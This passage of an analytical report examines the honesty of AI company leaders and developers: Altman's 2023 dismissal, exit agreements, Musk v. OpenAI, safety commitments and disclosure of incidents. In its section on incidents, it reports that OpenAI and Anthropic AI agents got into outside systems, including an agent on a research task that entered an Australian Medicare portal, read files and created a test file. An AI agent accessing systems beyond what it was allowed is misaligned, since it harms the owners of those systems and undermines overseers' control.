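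The review was also not independent verification, because OpenAI's directors chose the firm. Altman wrote in his message to staff that he looked forward to working closely with the three directors on "these crucial steps", which included the review of his own dismissal. He may have meant the other steps, such as recruiting more directors. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

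OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report that OpenAI did not publish. In April 2026 Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in *The New Yorker* that directors had received oral briefings. Altman told the two reporters he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received one. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Companies often have ordinary reasons to keep such findings private, since witnesses speak more freely in confidence and opponents in court can use whatever is disclosed. But outsiders then have only the company's description of an inquiry into its own chief executive.

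### Exit agreements and former staff

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose profit shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the provision allowing it should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back earned shares. OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

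The signature is evidence against his claim that he didn't know, but it doesn't disprove it, because chief executives sign many papers drafted by their lawyers without reading them closely. Whatever he knew, the agreements made it less likely that anyone would expose a false statement by the company, even if neither the employees nor the executives became less honest. Suppose five former employees know of such a statement and each has a 20% chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If fear of losing their shares cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one speaks up falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

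### The New Yorker's investigation

Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people. They obtained about 70 pages of Sutskever's memos, a count that probably includes a similar memo about Brockman. Tech Brew reported that they also used more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he left in 2020 to found a competitor, Anthropic.

The commentator thezvi quotes the article at length in *OpenAI #16*. He considers it mostly fair, though sometimes written to make events look suspicious. He distrusts Altman but finds his account of the quarrel with Musk more accurate than Musk's. The table lists allegations from the article and from Toner's 2024 interview. "General denial" means Altman's testimony in May 2026 that he did not accept descriptions of him as dishonest.

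| Allegation | Kind of evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Altman denied that a contract gave Microsoft the power to block mergers, even after Amodei read the clause aloud | Named account by Amodei (thezvi) | Altman doesn't remember this |
| He told Amodei and his sister Daniela that an executive had accused them of plotting a coup, then denied having said it | Amodei's notes and an unnamed person (thezvi) | He says he accused them only of "political behavior" |
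| In hours of briefings, he didn't tell directors that Microsoft had released an early ChatGPT in India without a required safety review | The magazine's reporting; a named researcher says the breach met with no response (thezvi) | General denial |
| He didn't tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT | Named account by Toner (Transformer) | General denial |
| He owned OpenAI's Startup Fund while claiming to have no financial interest in the company | Named account by Toner (Transformer) | OpenAI said in 2024 that the fund was in his name as a temporary measure |
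| He lied to other directors in order to get Toner off the board | Named account by Toner; earlier press reports (Transformer) | General denial |

The third, fourth and fifth allegations are that Altman left things unsaid. These would be failures of candour even if everything he told the board was true. The first is that he made a false statement, but people forget what is in long contracts, and Amodei's account doesn't explain what Altman could have gained by denying words on the page in front of them.

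Farrow and Marantz also reported that, in his early days as chief executive, Altman privately agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. The board was alarmed when it later found out. All three men confirmed the pact, but Altman disputed the magazine's description of it as a deal for the job, and Brockman said it was informal and that Altman had offered it unprompted. It would be unusual for someone hungry for power to offer two colleagues the means to remove him. But candour would have required Altman to tell the board about the pact, because the board was legally responsible for choosing the chief executive.

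### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity and had enriched themselves. He wanted both men removed and $150 billion in damages paid to the non-profit. The three-week trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 put much of the 2023 dispute on the court record.

Toner testified by video that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", and not on any single cause. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported Murati's testimony that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Her testimony matters because much of Sutskever's memo had depended on her, and she was now giving her account directly.

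Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was honest, he first answered "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes. He repeatedly said he hadn't seen the testimony of the former colleagues who had criticised him. When the lawyer asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that.

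On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not weigh the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, still said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk said he would appeal and told his followers that anyone who had followed the case knew that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

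Neither claim follows from a ruling about a deadline. The lawsuit was about Musk's donations and OpenAI's conversion into a business, so even a verdict on the merits might not have settled whether Altman misled his board.

### Accusers who became rivals

Savitt called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk has his own AI company, but he is not the only one of Altman's former colleagues to become a rival. Amodei runs Anthropic, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Murati left to start her own company. On a podcast in November 2026, the interviewer asked Altman why all four had gone their separate ways. Without naming anyone, Altman replied that many people come to trust only themselves to build the technology because so much is at stake, as Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reported.

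Toner had co-written a paper that criticised the excitement around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot, though she didn't found a competitor. Altman objected to the paper before the board dismissed him, and The Decoder reports a claim that he then played directors off against each other to remove her. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He remembered Toner as the director most in favour and said he was very unhappy about the proposal.

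These are good reasons to read the accusations carefully, but the dates suggest that rivalry doesn't fully explain them. Amodei took his notes while he worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever wrote his memo the year before he left. But there was also plenty of rivalry inside the company. According to Sutskever, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

Sutskever also had a financial reason to keep quiet. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If his testimony had lowered the company's value by 1%, he would have lost about $70 million. He was not an ally of Toner's either. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for her to publish her paper while she was a director, and he had at one point supported removing her.

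D'Angelo would be the most useful witness because he voted to dismiss Altman and was still on the board when it declared full confidence in Altman after the review. He could say whether he had come to think the accusations were false, or true but forgivable.

### Character, office or opportunity

Even if the main accusations are true, showing that power made Altman less honest would require evidence that he was more honest before he had it, and the accounts suggest he wasn't. Amodei's accounts go back to the 2019 deal with Microsoft, when OpenAI was far smaller. Unnamed people told Farrow and Marantz that when the board pressed Altman after his dismissal to admit to a pattern of deception, he said, "I can't change my personality." He doesn't recall saying this.

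The claim about Y Combinator would extend the pattern further back, but it is the weakest of these claims. Sutskever heard it third-hand, and Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputes *The New Yorker*'s account of how Altman left. Altman remembers the job as a lesson in restraint. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as saying that he could "at best" govern the start-ups Y Combinator invested in, not rule them.

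Proof that Altman was dishonest at Y Combinator would count against the idea that running OpenAI changed him, but it wouldn't show that he was dishonest before he had power. He became Y Combinator's president in 2014, and founders who wanted its money and contacts already had reason to please him. Evidence of his earlier character would have to come from people who knew him when nobody depended on him. Their memories would also need to be treated with caution, because people who have decided that someone is a liar tend to remember old misunderstandings as lies.

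Sutskever's view is closer to the selection explanation. He testified in October 2025 that whoever ends up in charge of very advanced AI will probably be good at gaining and using power, that a saint would find it very hard to get there, and that the choice will be like choosing between politicians. The failed dismissal nearly two years earlier may have influenced his view.

Opportunity would also explain the accusations well. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about a company. McCauley learned of the release in India because an employee took her aside as she left a meeting, and Toner learned what the safety panel had approved because she asked for the papers. A more ordinary chief executive might also have left things out if he expected nobody to ask. The new board set up an anonymous hotline for staff, which gives directors another source of information.

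The case can't show how often power has any of these effects, because it covers one company and has no comparison. It is also famous because the board accused its chief executive and lost, while boards that ask hard questions and get honest answers rarely make the news.

The failed dismissal is better evidence about checks on power, since nobody disputes the main facts. The board had the legal right to remove Altman and used it, but it couldn't keep him out once staff could leave for a major investor that was ready to hire them. In the earlier example of a chief executive considering fraud, the expected penalty depended on her chance of losing her job if caught. At OpenAI, it also depended on whether the dismissal would last, since Altman was back within a week.

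Better preparation might have changed the outcome. The directors gave the staff no examples, didn't warn any of the people whose support they needed, and hadn't heard Altman's side. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. If the board had completed an inquiry and had evidence it could publish, it might have kept enough of the staff to make the dismissal last. But it would have needed weeks to gather that evidence from people who worked for Altman, without him finding out.

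## Do frontier AI developers keep their promises and report their failures?

OpenAI's directors could ask for documents when they doubted something Altman had told them, but the public has to rely largely on what frontier AI developers choose to publish. Researchers have scored these publications against promises the companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024. The biggest developers can point to some evidence that they kept most of their promises to the White House, but these scores are a poor measure of honesty because the companies write the documents being scored. How soon a company reports an embarrassing failure is more revealing. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) got into other people's systems, and outsiders sometimes heard about it late or from someone other than the company responsible.

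### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and report what the models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

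The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%.

A "no" means that the researchers found too little evidence, so these figures aren't the share of promises that each company kept. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the other five companies would then have to average 73%, and none scored above 67%.) Some of the eleven may have good security but keep the details private because they could help thieves.

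The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, though many of them don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

Wang and colleagues left out press reports and leaks to be fair to the companies. As a result, a company could lie in its documents and score as well as one that told the truth, which is the biggest problem with using the scores to judge honesty.

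Many of the promises were also too vague to break. For example, the companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams. It would be easier to tell whether they had broken a promise to take a specific action by a set date.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Twenty companies made a more definite promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish a safety framework explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the intolerable level.

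Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had not. The eight include Mistral AI, Inflection AI and all three Chinese signatories. This is better evidence of broken promises than anything in the White House scores, although a company that openly publishes nothing isn't deceiving anyone about it.

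*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The table gives the scores of the eight companies that were in both studies.

| Company | Evidence for White House promises | Safety framework |
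|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues assessed whether a company had published any adequate evidence, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much its framework committed it to do. A company with a very low framework score may have kept all its promises but made very few. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for phrases such as "may consider", which let a company do as it likes without breaking a promise. A company has reason to use such phrases if it plans to keep its options open, but so does an honest company that doesn't yet know what it will be able to do.

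Rankings like this depend heavily on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google here, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety work, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also wrote their paper at SaferAI, which helped G42, the company that came third with 24%, write its framework. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so that others can check them.

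A detailed framework isn't evidence that a company follows it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI, Elon Musk's company, released its model Grok 4 without a report of its safety tests, though it had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

By 2026 some companies were weakening promises they had made. In July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, gave no company a grade above C+. Its evaluators thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

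The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures can't keep up. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

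Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests had proved too uncertain to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. An executive told Time magazine more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

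Suppose a company promises to stop training if its models become able to help someone make a biological weapon. It could break this promise secretly, by training past that point and hiding the test results, which would also be deceptive. It could break the promise openly, by announcing that the model had passed that point and that training would continue. Nobody would then be deceived about the danger. Or it could revise the promise before its models reached that point, by announcing that it no longer intended to stop. Governments and customers would then have time to react, but an engineer who joined the company because of the promise would still have reason to feel misled.

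Anthropic wrote that it was revising its policy before its models reached the higher levels. It announced the new policy publicly and gave its reasons, and it had always intended the policy to be a "living document". Much of this is easy to accept, but it is hard to say how early the revision came. Anthropic wrote that some models had clearly approached its thresholds and that it couldn't be sure whether they had passed them, though it says it applied the relevant safeguards anyway. It had also left the requirements for the most capable models largely undefined. When a company sets a threshold, judges how close its models are to it and can rewrite the rule, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed the rule early or just in time.

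xAI's case looks worse on timing, though its promise was weaker. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework that xAI published in August had no such thresholds. A draft is not a promise, but removing a limit that a model has already exceeded is hard to describe as planning ahead.

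Anthropic's original promise may also have been less than candid. Anthropic writes that it recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. It could also have expected rivals to keep going during a pause, since they are the main reason a pause would be expensive. A more candid promise in 2023 might have been to pause if others did too.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, is fairly favorable to the change. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi argues that walking back promises hurts a company even if it never meant them as hard commitments and had strong reasons to retreat. Both views can be right, since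 Anthropic was open about changing its mind and people have less reason to rely on its next promise.

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with promises of more disclosure. It now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade its own progress towards them. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which outside experts will review in some circumstances. When it announced the policy, none of its models required an outside review, though it was running trials. Anthropic will appoint the reviewers itself, and promises to choose experts without major conflicts of interest. This is better than no review but falls short of independent verification.

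This episode is poor evidence that power corrupts. Anthropic says it gave up the promise partly because it lacked the power to make its rivals stop as well.

### Who told the public first

A company can choose when to announce a policy change and how to explain it. It has less control over accidents, so they are a better test of whether it will volunteer bad news. The table covers four cases involving OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents and outside systems. The dates for the incident at Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, both from August 2026. Those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report.

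| Company and outside system | When it happened | When the company knew | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | During tests dating back to April | By 30 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July, a day before the press coverage |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and the prime minister told the public about two weeks later |
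| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part later that month |
| OpenAI: a German wiki | At least weeks before it became public | Weeks before it became public, according to Reuters | The press reported it, and OpenAI then confirmed it |

In all three of OpenAI's cases, someone else told the public first. OpenAI couldn't have gone first in the Hugging Face case, because it didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. The wiki case is more troubling because Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident didn't clearly count as either. Gizmodo's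 *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI's reply that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. That is fair, but OpenAI could have disclosed the incident without a standard.

Anthropic announced its own breaches, but some may have been about three months old by then. Four cases are also too few to rank the two companies. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more to report than one that never looks, so a long list of incidents can be a sign of candour.

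### Eighty-four days

The Medicare case is the easiest to examine because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened almost hour by hour. OpenAI had given an agent a research task about medical spending, and the agent got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

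Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained that OpenAI took 84 days to tell anyone about the breach. He counted from the American date of the breach; in Australian time, it was 83 days from the breach on 19 June to the email on 10 September. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so the company took up to 54 days to notice it and at least another 29 to tell the agency.

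Slow detection may therefore explain nearly two-thirds of the delay. OpenAI could not disclose the breach before finding it, which it did while reviewing "billions" of past training and test runs. But a company decides how closely to watch its agents, and OpenAI began this review only after the Hugging Face attack had embarrassed it.

The remaining 29 days are better evidence of how candid OpenAI was. OpenAI explained that it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It also said that it had meant to finish investigating before sending agencies a full account, and conceded that it had been too slow to pass on its early findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

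Legal caution may also have contributed to the delay. Australian officials are considering whether the breach was a crime, and any company in that position would want to be careful about what it put in writing. This would make the delay easier to understand but not candid, since the facts that worry a company's lawyers are often the ones the other side most needs to know.

Security researchers have a better reason for delay. They often keep quiet about a flaw until its owner has fixed it, so that criminals can't use it. But this is no reason to wait a month before telling the owner. Services Australia took its portal offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI's security team had documented the breach. For most of that time the agency couldn't protect itself, because it didn't know about the flaw.

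Albanese also objected to how OpenAI had told the agency. The email, about a "security vulnerability", went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI may have been following its usual practice, since its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* generally commits it to reporting flaws in other people's software through whatever channel they have set up. But that policy is meant for someone who finds a flaw, and OpenAI's agent had also used this one to get in. The email was not a lie, and it disclosed that the model had read program files and created a test file on the server, but its form made it easy to overlook.

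The government caused some of the delay in telling the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. During those nine days, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The victim may have wanted silence too, so a late public announcement is not by itself evidence that the company wanted to hide something.

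On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehavior, along with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track", though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these as soon as possible. The distinction makes sense for security, but readers may hear first about the incidents that harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

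We can't tell whether power made anyone at OpenAI less honest without knowing whether smaller companies report similar breaches faster. The delay does fit the opportunity explanation, because only OpenAI had the records of what its agent had done, and it could decide when to share them. Albanese says Altman acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch", which suggests that OpenAI had no settled rule requiring it to tell victims quickly.

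### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much AI companies disclose in general, rather than how they handle particular pieces of bad news. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions about such things as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use the models. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-maker Midjourney each got 14.

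The fall from 58 to 41 looks like a collapse in openness, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers changed the questions and raised the bar for several of them. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would be

(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49,

so about half of the fall disappears.

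Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled one themselves, which could have lowered its score if they missed anything.

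Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. They may disclose more because a bank choosing an AI supplier can demand answers before it signs a contract, while someone using a free chatbot can't. If so, companies disclose more to people who can refuse them. But this pattern rests on only three companies, and IBM may care more about openness than its competitors do.

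A company can score low without being dishonest. If it says nothing about its training data, it hasn't lied about it, and it may have no duty to disclose it. Withholding information becomes dishonest when the company has promised to publish it. British lawmakers criticized Google's delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

### Bad news in system cards

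Developers often publish a system card, or model card, with a new model to report how it did in tests of its abilities and dangers. These documents can include results that make the company look bad. Such results are stronger evidence of candour than good ones, because a company that wanted to hide problems would have left them out.

An admission is stronger evidence of honesty the more it could hurt the company making it. Anthropic wrote in its February post that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk from them is low. That is a serious admission, but it also implies that the models are very capable, which may appeal to customers and investors. An admission with no such benefit is stronger evidence. For example, OpenAI has described using AI models to search old ChatGPT conversations for places where a user's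 mood soured, and then to look for anything ChatGPT had done wrong. Examples of a chatbot upsetting its users seem unlikely to help sell it.

Companies also choose which tests to run and how much to reveal about them. Wan and colleagues found that most developers published results about their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before its release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which readers need to know to judge whether a model scored well because it had already seen the answers.

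## Do these findings apply to the people who control frontier AI?

None of the studies described so far tested the people who run frontier AI developers, so how far the findings apply to them is a matter of judgement. The findings about opportunity apply best, because they depend on who can check and remove a leader. The evidence that power changes people's characters was already weak, and it applies least well here. Competition between developers may also cause some of the deception that people blame on power.

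### Who can remove the leader

The table shows who could remove the leader at five developers in late 2026.

| Developer and leader | Who holds the votes | Who can remove the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors | The directors, whom the Foundation can replace |
| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | Seven co-founders share 50.1% of the votes, but a trust elects four of the seven directors | The board, where the trust's four directors are a majority |
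| Google: Sundar Pichai | Larry Page has 27.4% and Sergey Brin 25.3% of the votes in Alphabet, the parent company | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg has 61% | The board on paper, but Zuckerberg can replace it |
| xAI: Elon Musk | Musk has about 82% of the votes in SpaceX, the parent company | Only Musk |

Musk has the most secure position. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its Class B shares carry ten votes each. A later SpaceX amendment put his share of the votes at 82.4%, or slightly less if the banks sold extra shares. At most companies where founders hold extra votes, the board can still formally dismiss the chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. At SpaceX, only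 a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk, and he controls most of them. Pension fund officials who objected wrote that, "as a mathematical matter", he would have to vote against himself to be removed (Fortune, 2026).

Zuckerberg has 61% of Meta's votes but only about 13% of its shares, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Investors regularly propose giving every share one vote. Supporters say that 84% of outside shareholders backed this in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. But if outsiders have 39% of the votes, that support is only 33% of the total, so the proposal fails whenever Zuckerberg opposes it. It was on the ballot again in 2026, when all the outside investors' proposals failed, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets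 big on AI* (2026).

Pichai runs Google but has less than 1% of the votes, while Page and Brin together have 52.7%, according to Alphabet (2026). Neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, so each needs the other or some outside shareholders to win a vote.

Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei needs the support of three of the other six, who include his sister Daniela, the company's president. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

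The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elects the majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trust can't directly dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), claims that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, which would make the trust a weaker check than the table suggests. Anthropic has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

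OpenAI's board can still dismiss Altman, as it did in 2023. The Foundation can appoint and replace the company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring add, in Not For Private Gain's *November update*, that the Foundation can halt a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring for a year and obtained commitments from OpenAI, so the company faces some pressure from officials it didn't choose.

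But the OpenAI Foundation is closely tied to the company it oversees. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and the two new directors it announced, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards at once. The Foundation also owns 26% of the company and will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A director who suspected Altman of misleading investors would know that exposing him could cost the Foundation billions of dollars.

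These rules are better at showing where a check is missing than where one works, as Altman's quick return in 2023 showed.

### Students, executives and mayors

The next table compares the people in the studies with the people who control frontier AI.

| | Students in experiments | Executives of listed companies | Mayors | Controllers of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove them? | The experimenter, within the hour | Usually the board or shareholders | Voters | A board at some companies, nobody at xAI |
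| Can outsiders verify what they say? | Yes, at least across a group | Partly, through auditors and regulators | Partly, where there are local media and councils | Often not, because the company has the records |
| What can they gain from deceit? | A few dollars | Often millions | Re-election, bribes | Up to billions, and a lead over rivals |
| How were they selected? | By lottery | Boards promoted or hired them | They ran and won | Most founded the company |
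| How many subordinates must cooperate? | None | At least a finance chief | Some officials | Many, for now |

The experiments with students would apply to the people who control frontier AI only if an effect produced in minutes lasted through years in office. Recalling power also had no reliable effect on cheating in the larger experiments. Holding real office might even reduce dishonesty, since Wei and Jiao found that actually having power directly made people more restrained.

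The Swiss experiment is more useful, because selfishness rose most when the largest possible gain tripled. This carries over if billionaires respond to larger prizes as students do. Amodei had about 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price, so a 1% rise would add about $200 million. He has promised to give away 80% of his stake, which would leave him with about $40 million of that gain. Someone this rich may not care about either sum, but he may care a great deal about being the first to build a very powerful AI.

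The studies of executives are the most relevant to the people who control frontier AI. The link they found between fraud and executives appointing their own colleagues should also hold wherever an AI developer's leader chooses the people who check safety claims, as long as those claims are specific enough to be false.

It is often hard to show that a claim about AI safety is false. Accountants have detailed rules about when a sale counts as revenue, so an investigator can show that a figure broke them, but developers have no comparable rules for deciding when a model is "safe enough to release". An honest engineer and a dishonest one could both describe the same model that way. Lies about safety may therefore be harder to catch than lies about profit, and even at audited companies, about two-thirds of frauds seem to go undetected. Because the standard is vague, some claims critics call lies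 are only optimistic guesses.

The findings apply almost directly to financial statements. SpaceX and Anthropic both sold shares to the public in 2026, so they now have outside investors who can sue over false accounts. They also face high expectations, which Chu, Dechow and their colleagues found at companies that manipulated earnings. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in its third quarter but had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. None of this is evidence that either company has misreported anything.

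The evidence from mayors applies to company leaders if being watched affects them as it affects politicians. In Brazil, mayors' declared wealth grew faster where fewer people were watching. Voters cannot remove Zuckerberg, but journalists, courts and former employees can watch him. The Spanish mayors' coin toss is much less relevant to AI, because the study never compared mayors with anyone else.

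### The case against applying the findings

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still object to applying them to a handful of people at AI companies. In the study of employees who threw a virtual die, 46% of the powerful ones lied, compared with 29% of the others. In random groups of five, we would expect 2.3 liars among the powerful and 1.5 among the others. Most of the powerful employees told the truth, so it would be unfair and unscientific to treat Altman or Amodei as a probable liar because of his job.

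The leaders of AI companies are also unusual. Most founded or co-founded their companies rather than being promoted or elected to lead them. They may be more ambitious than the average manager, or more devoted to a cause. We can't tell which from studies of managers, and a pattern found among supervisors may be absent or reversed among founders.

The people who control frontier AI are also watched unusually closely. Two journalists interviewed more than 100 people about Altman, and his former colleagues have testified about him under oath. Rival companies hire each other's staff and learn from them what happened inside. Most studies of fraud include many companies that get no such attention, such as obscure manufacturers.

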